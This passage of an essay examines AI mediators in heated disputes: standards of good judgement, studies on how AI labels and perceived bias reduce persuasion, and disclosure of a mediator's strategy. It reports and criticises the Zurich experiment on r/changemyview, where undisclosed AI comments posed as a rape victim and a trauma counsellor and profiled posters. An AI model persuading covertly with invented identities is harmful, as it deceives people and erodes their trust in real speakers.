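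Another possible standard is even-handedness, or applying the same test to both sides. Suppose Dana accepts "most voters want the death penalty, so we should keep it" and rejects "most countries have given up the death penalty, so we should too". Both arguments appeal to a majority. She may have a reason to treat them differently, such as a belief that a country's own voters should decide its laws. If she has none, she is judging the arguments by their conclusions. Researchers could test for this with pairs of arguments that share a structure but support opposite sides. They would have to choose the pairs carefully, and someone could still pass by accepting both arguments uncritically.

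A more mathematical standard comes from the Bayesian approach to argument, on which a strong argument is one that should change a reasonable person's beliefs a lot. The rule is:

odds after the argument = odds before it × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if it is false)

Suppose murders would fall in 80% of states that adopt the death penalty if it deters, and in 60% if it doesn't. A fall in murders then multiplies the odds of deterrence by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. Someone who thought deterrence was 50% likely should now think it is only 57% likely, so Dana's evidence supports her view only slightly. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that this approach can also account for a source's reliability, which traditional ways of evaluating arguments don't address. If there is a 30% chance that the source would report a fall whatever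 had happened, the same reader should move to only 54%. Giving an argument a lower rating because its source is unreliable can therefore be good judgement.

Two people can start from different beliefs and both reason well by this standard, so it suits heated disputes. It is much harder to apply to moral claims, such as the claim that murderers deserve to die, because people disagree about whether moral claims have probabilities at all, and no one can count how often they turn out to be true. For values, people can at most use the standard to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent with each other.

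Good judgement could also mean understanding the views one rejects. Luis would pass this test if he could state Dana's case in words she accepted, including the part about what murderers deserve. The test is fairer than depolarisation to people with extreme but considered views, because it doesn't require them to move towards the middle. Researchers could ask people on Dana's side to mark Luis's summary without telling them who wrote it. But a person can describe a view accurately without having weighed it, and the test would be invalid if a mediator wrote the summary for him.

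Finally, a judgement may be better if it survives further thought. Luis might change his mind after talking to a mediator, then read the best replies from both sides. If he still holds his new view a month later, his change of mind seems more considered than if he had dropped the view. Stubborn people would also meet this standard, so it only helps alongside a test of whether they understood the replies.

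These standards can conflict. A mediator that teaches Dana to explain Luis's view sympathetically may also make her less willing to notice that one of his arguments contradicts itself. Someone designing an experiment on a dispute about values therefore has to choose which kind of judgement the mediator should improve, and that choice depends partly on values too.

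## Does it matter who people think the mediator is?

Suppose a mediator tells Dana that murder rates can fall for reasons unrelated to executions. How seriously she takes this may depend on whether she thinks it comes from a person, an AI or a political opponent, even though the point is equally sound in each case. If so, part of the effect that researchers attribute to the mediator's strategy comes from the speaker's reputation, and the same prompt could work well on one platform and badly on another. Researchers can test for this by keeping the messages or the model the same and changing what people believe about the speaker.

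### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, changed how participants saw ChatGPT just before they talked to it. Each of the 2,144 US participants held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then had three turns to persuade them of the economists' view and was instructed not to fabricate evidence.

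Before the chat, a quarter of participants saw a screen with no information about the model. Another quarter read an even-handed warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. Some of them got a stronger version of this warning, which also described the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It showed Republicans a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats one of him with Donald Trump.

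Without a warning, the chat reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. After the strong warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The lighter warning cut the effect by 23%, so the details about Altman added little. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22% after the strong warning. The even-handed warning made no detectable difference.

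Republicans and Democrats read opposite claims about the same model, so its reputation made it less persuasive, not any real difference in its politics. In a single short chat, a bad reputation reduced the model's persuasive effect by about a quarter.

GPT-4.1 was acting as a persuader, so a mediator might lose more or less influence. The two sides might also trust a mediator unequally from the start. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If Dana is a Republican and Luis a Democrat, she may discount a mediator's criticism of her study more than he discounts criticism of his.

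### More careful or more dismissive?

A warning could improve people's judgement by making them check a model's claims, or it could give them an excuse to ignore those claims. To find out which had happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had GPT-5 mini compare pairs of transcripts and choose the one in which the person argued more and, in a separate round, the one in which the person was more dismissive. They combined about 30 comparisons for each transcript into a score.

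After the strong warning, people wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. However, people can argue hard without being careful. Edwards and Smith found that people work harder to refute arguments against their own beliefs, and DiGiuseppe and Robison think this kind of motivated reasoning best fits their transcripts.

Another result also suggests that the warnings made people suspicious rather than careful. A supposedly left-leaning model that argues against rent control is arguing against its bias, which should make it more credible to a Republican who likes rent control. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the participant's mistaken belief matched their party's position. Some participants may not have thought of rent control as a left-wing policy, though, and splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise.

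The experiment could not have shown the main benefit of a warning, because the model always defended the position with expert support. On these topics, extra resistance usually left people further from the economists' view. If the model had also made some bad arguments, a useful warning would have led people to reject more of those while still accepting the good ones.

The strong warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. Such warnings could therefore make it harder to use AI in disputes.

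### Identical messages from an AI and a person

People may also react to the mere fact that a mediator is an AI. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project whose collaborators include Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, tested this with heated conversations written by language models. Each conversation ended with a facilitator's message labeled as either AI or human. The text was the same under both labels, so any difference in the ratings came from the label.

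Participants rated the AI facilitator lower on both warmth and competence. The researchers had expected people to see it as cold but capable, and suggest that people doubt an AI's social judgement in emotional discussions. Of the ten types of intervention tested, people consistently preferred emotional validation, perspective-taking and attempts to bridge the two positions. They least liked appeals to norms, which are messages about what other people do or what the community expects. Dana and Luis's readers would therefore probably prefer "I can see that this matters to both of you" to "Most people here manage to disagree without insults", though neither message would help them evaluate the two studies.

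People who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were substantially less averse to it than people who had not, so the penalty may shrink as AI mediators become familiar. But the project's summary gives no effect sizes, so the penalty could be too small to matter in practice even if it is statistically reliable.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers a possible reason for the lower warmth ratings. It reports that people treat a message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character when it is labelled as written with AI's help. An apology, for example, is a weaker sign that someone cares if software wrote it. The same may be true of a mediator's sympathy. This effect could also make a rewording assistant like the one Argyle and colleagues tested less effective. If Dana learned that software had written Luis's polite sentence, she might no longer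 take it as a sign that he respected her.

Labels affect conversations as well as ratings of a single message. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised experiments in which 492 people had 15-minute online interactions. In emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was presented as human. The AI was evidently good at choosing what to write, but people felt less close to it when they knew it was an AI.

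A mediator may not need people to feel close to it, and spectators' ratings may not predict how disputants respond. The facilitation project therefore planned a second study of live conversations between pairs of people who disagree. An AI facilitator steps in when, for example, someone makes an unsupported claim or both people keep restating their own views. It then waits for at least eight more messages before stepping in again. A second AI invites the quieter person to speak. The facilitator's prompts keep its style as constant as possible, so that the study compares what it contributes rather than how it says it. The study was still under way when the researchers described it, and they do not appear to have published its results.

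### A bot that adds missing arguments

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi tested an AI label in live group discussions. Groups of four or five people in the UK spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments on the subject from 66 European experts. After two, five and eight minutes, their ArgumentBot compared the chat with the list, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned, and posted it with the words "Have you considered". It didn't ask anyone to reply.

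The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. In the second, the researchers varied the name shown beside the bot's messages. They counted the distinct arguments in participants' comments, leaving out the bot's.

| Name shown in the second experiment | Average number of distinct arguments per group | Effect on each person's number of arguments, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
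| No bot | 15.4 | – |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | 0.23 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | 0.15 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | 0.06 |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 |

The bot still broadened discussions when its name revealed that it was an AI moderator. Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions with and without the AI label, and concluded that being open about AI does not undermine the bot. However, its effect was about a third smaller with the label, and the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a real loss of that size.

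Being called a moderator may have mattered more than being called an AI. Without an AI label, "Alex (Moderator)" had a clearly larger effect than plain "Alex", although it removed no content and both drew on the same list. Its messages were also highlighted in orange, so people may simply have noticed them more. Plain "Alex" broadened the discussion in the first experiment, but this did not replicate in the second.

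The lack of a clear label effect is more surprising because the subject was healthcare AI. The bot sometimes argued that AI would make healthcare more reliable, which might have seemed self-serving coming from an AI. But healthcare AI is a less heated subject than the death penalty, and people may care more about who is speaking when they already distrust the other side.

People in groups with a moderator bot felt that the discussion represented their own and others' views less well, by about 0.19 standard deviations in the second experiment. The drop was almost the same with and without the AI label, so people seem to have disliked the interruptions rather than the fact that an AI made them. The bot's arguments often did not fit what people were discussing. Its list of arguments also left out fringe opinions, which may have made people who held them feel excluded. The researchers did not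 test whether people could tell strong arguments from weak ones, so seeing a wider range of arguments may not have improved their judgement.

### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". The users did not know they were in an experiment or that an AI had written some of the replies.

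According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, 9% to 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta, depending on the version, compared with 3% of people's direct replies. One version used another model to infer the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments. It earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for a version without this information, so the profiling brought no clear benefit.

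The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because one model wrote 16 drafts of each comment and another chose the best, whereas the human figure includes replies that took no such effort. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted.

The AI also gave itself false identities. The CMV Mod Team (2025), who moderate the forum, reported in a post headed *META* that these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers can reasonably treat a claim of personal experience as evidence. If Luis says that his brother was wrongly sentenced to death, Dana learns something about how often courts make mistakes, but only if the story is true. So the experiment can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from invented credentials. The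 draft reports that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it without saying so, but the comments had no AI label that could have put readers off.

The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people without their consent. A downloaded copy can't show how posters would respond to new messages, but the researchers could have recruited volunteers or asked another community.

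In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may go without consent. The risks must be no greater than those of everyday life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Studies within a community also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, and Hurst thinks the moderators had this role. She thinks the fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

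Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules and inform participants as much as possible. The university said the lead researcher had left before the study began and responsibility lay with the researchers. The committee issued a formal warning to the principal investigator, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the project yielded important insights. The researchers later apologised. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

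The experiment also harmed people the AI never answered. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether users will still trust that they aren't debating bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. A hidden mediator could do similar damage, even if it were kind and accurate, because Dana's readers might start to doubt messages from real people once they learned about it.

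### Telling people the strategy

Dana and Luis can learn from an AI label that the mediator is an AI, but not what it was instructed to do. The label would be the same whether the mediator was told to find flaws in both studies, concede something to each side, or reduce support for the death penalty. An operator could therefore label every message honestly and still conceal an attempt to steer their views.

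People also need to know the mediator's strategy to judge how much evidence a message provides. Suppose readers think that a mediator concedes 80% of good points and 20% of bad ones. When it concedes Dana's point, the odds that the point is good become four times as high (0.8/0.2), so a reader who was 50% sure should become 80% sure. But if the mediator is prompted to concede something to everyone, it may concede good and bad points equally often. In that case its concession is not evidence, and the reader should stay at 50%. A one-line notice such as "This assistant looks for something to acknowledge on each side" would keep readers from overrating the concession, while a label saying only that the mediator is an AI would not.

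Disclosing the strategy also lets people decide whether to consent to it. Someone may be happy for an AI to summarise an argument but not to moderate their opinions, and they can't make that choice if the operator reveals only that an AI is present. Opponents who know the strategy can also check whether the mediator follows it, and complain if it concedes to only one of them.

A chatbot can have a large effect on people's views without hiding that it is trying to persuade them, which may reassure operators who worry that openness will make a mediator useless. Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of effect when they told people that a chatbot would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion on an economic policy in an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that secretly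 argued against people's views whenever the subject came up moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise and may have had few chances to argue, so this difference doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument.

How an operator describes a mediator will probably matter. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the even-handed warning changed nothing, while a claim that the model favoured the other party reduced the model's effect by a quarter. Operators therefore have a reason to choose vague notices, which reassure people without telling them much. A notice that names the mediator's strategy would be more useful, but neither warning did this, so how it would affect people's judgement is unknown.

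Disclosure could also make some strategies less effective. Validation may feel hollow to people who know that a prompt requires it, and Dana might exaggerate her grievances if she knew that the mediator rewards them with concessions. These are reasons to test a disclosed strategy before relying on it, but not to hide it, since a strategy that works only while people misunderstand it is a poor way to improve their judgement.

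Researchers have a stronger case for withholding some details, because people may behave differently if they know exactly what an experiment is testing. Researchers can still ask people to consent to talking with an AI mediator that will use one of several listed strategies, and reveal which one afterwards. On a public forum, they would also need the moderators' permission. The notice should also appear beside each of the mediator's messages, because the several hundred people reading Dana and Luis's thread will not have seen what the two agreed to at the start.
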